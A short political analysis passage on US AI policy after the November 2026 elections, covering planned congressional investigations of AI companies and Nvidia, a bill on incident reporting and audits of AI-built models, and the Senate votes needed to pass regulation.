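Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises by incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies, data centres, surveillance and the industry's links with the White House. Nvidia is likely to get special attention. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive on 12 November in a scandal that raised national security questions, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its directors. Senators want to know why the president intervened, a question that doesn't depend on any view about AGI.

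The plans so far address concerns of both pessimists and present-harms critics. Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement, the recursive self-improvement that pessimists fear. Democrats and outside groups also want hearings on how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen.

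Passing a law is harder than arranging a hearing. Leading the Future's spokesman has pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats will need at least four Republicans to reach 60, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. An opponent of regulation has to win at only one of these stages, so a network that backs dozens of safe candidates may still succeed in blocking it.
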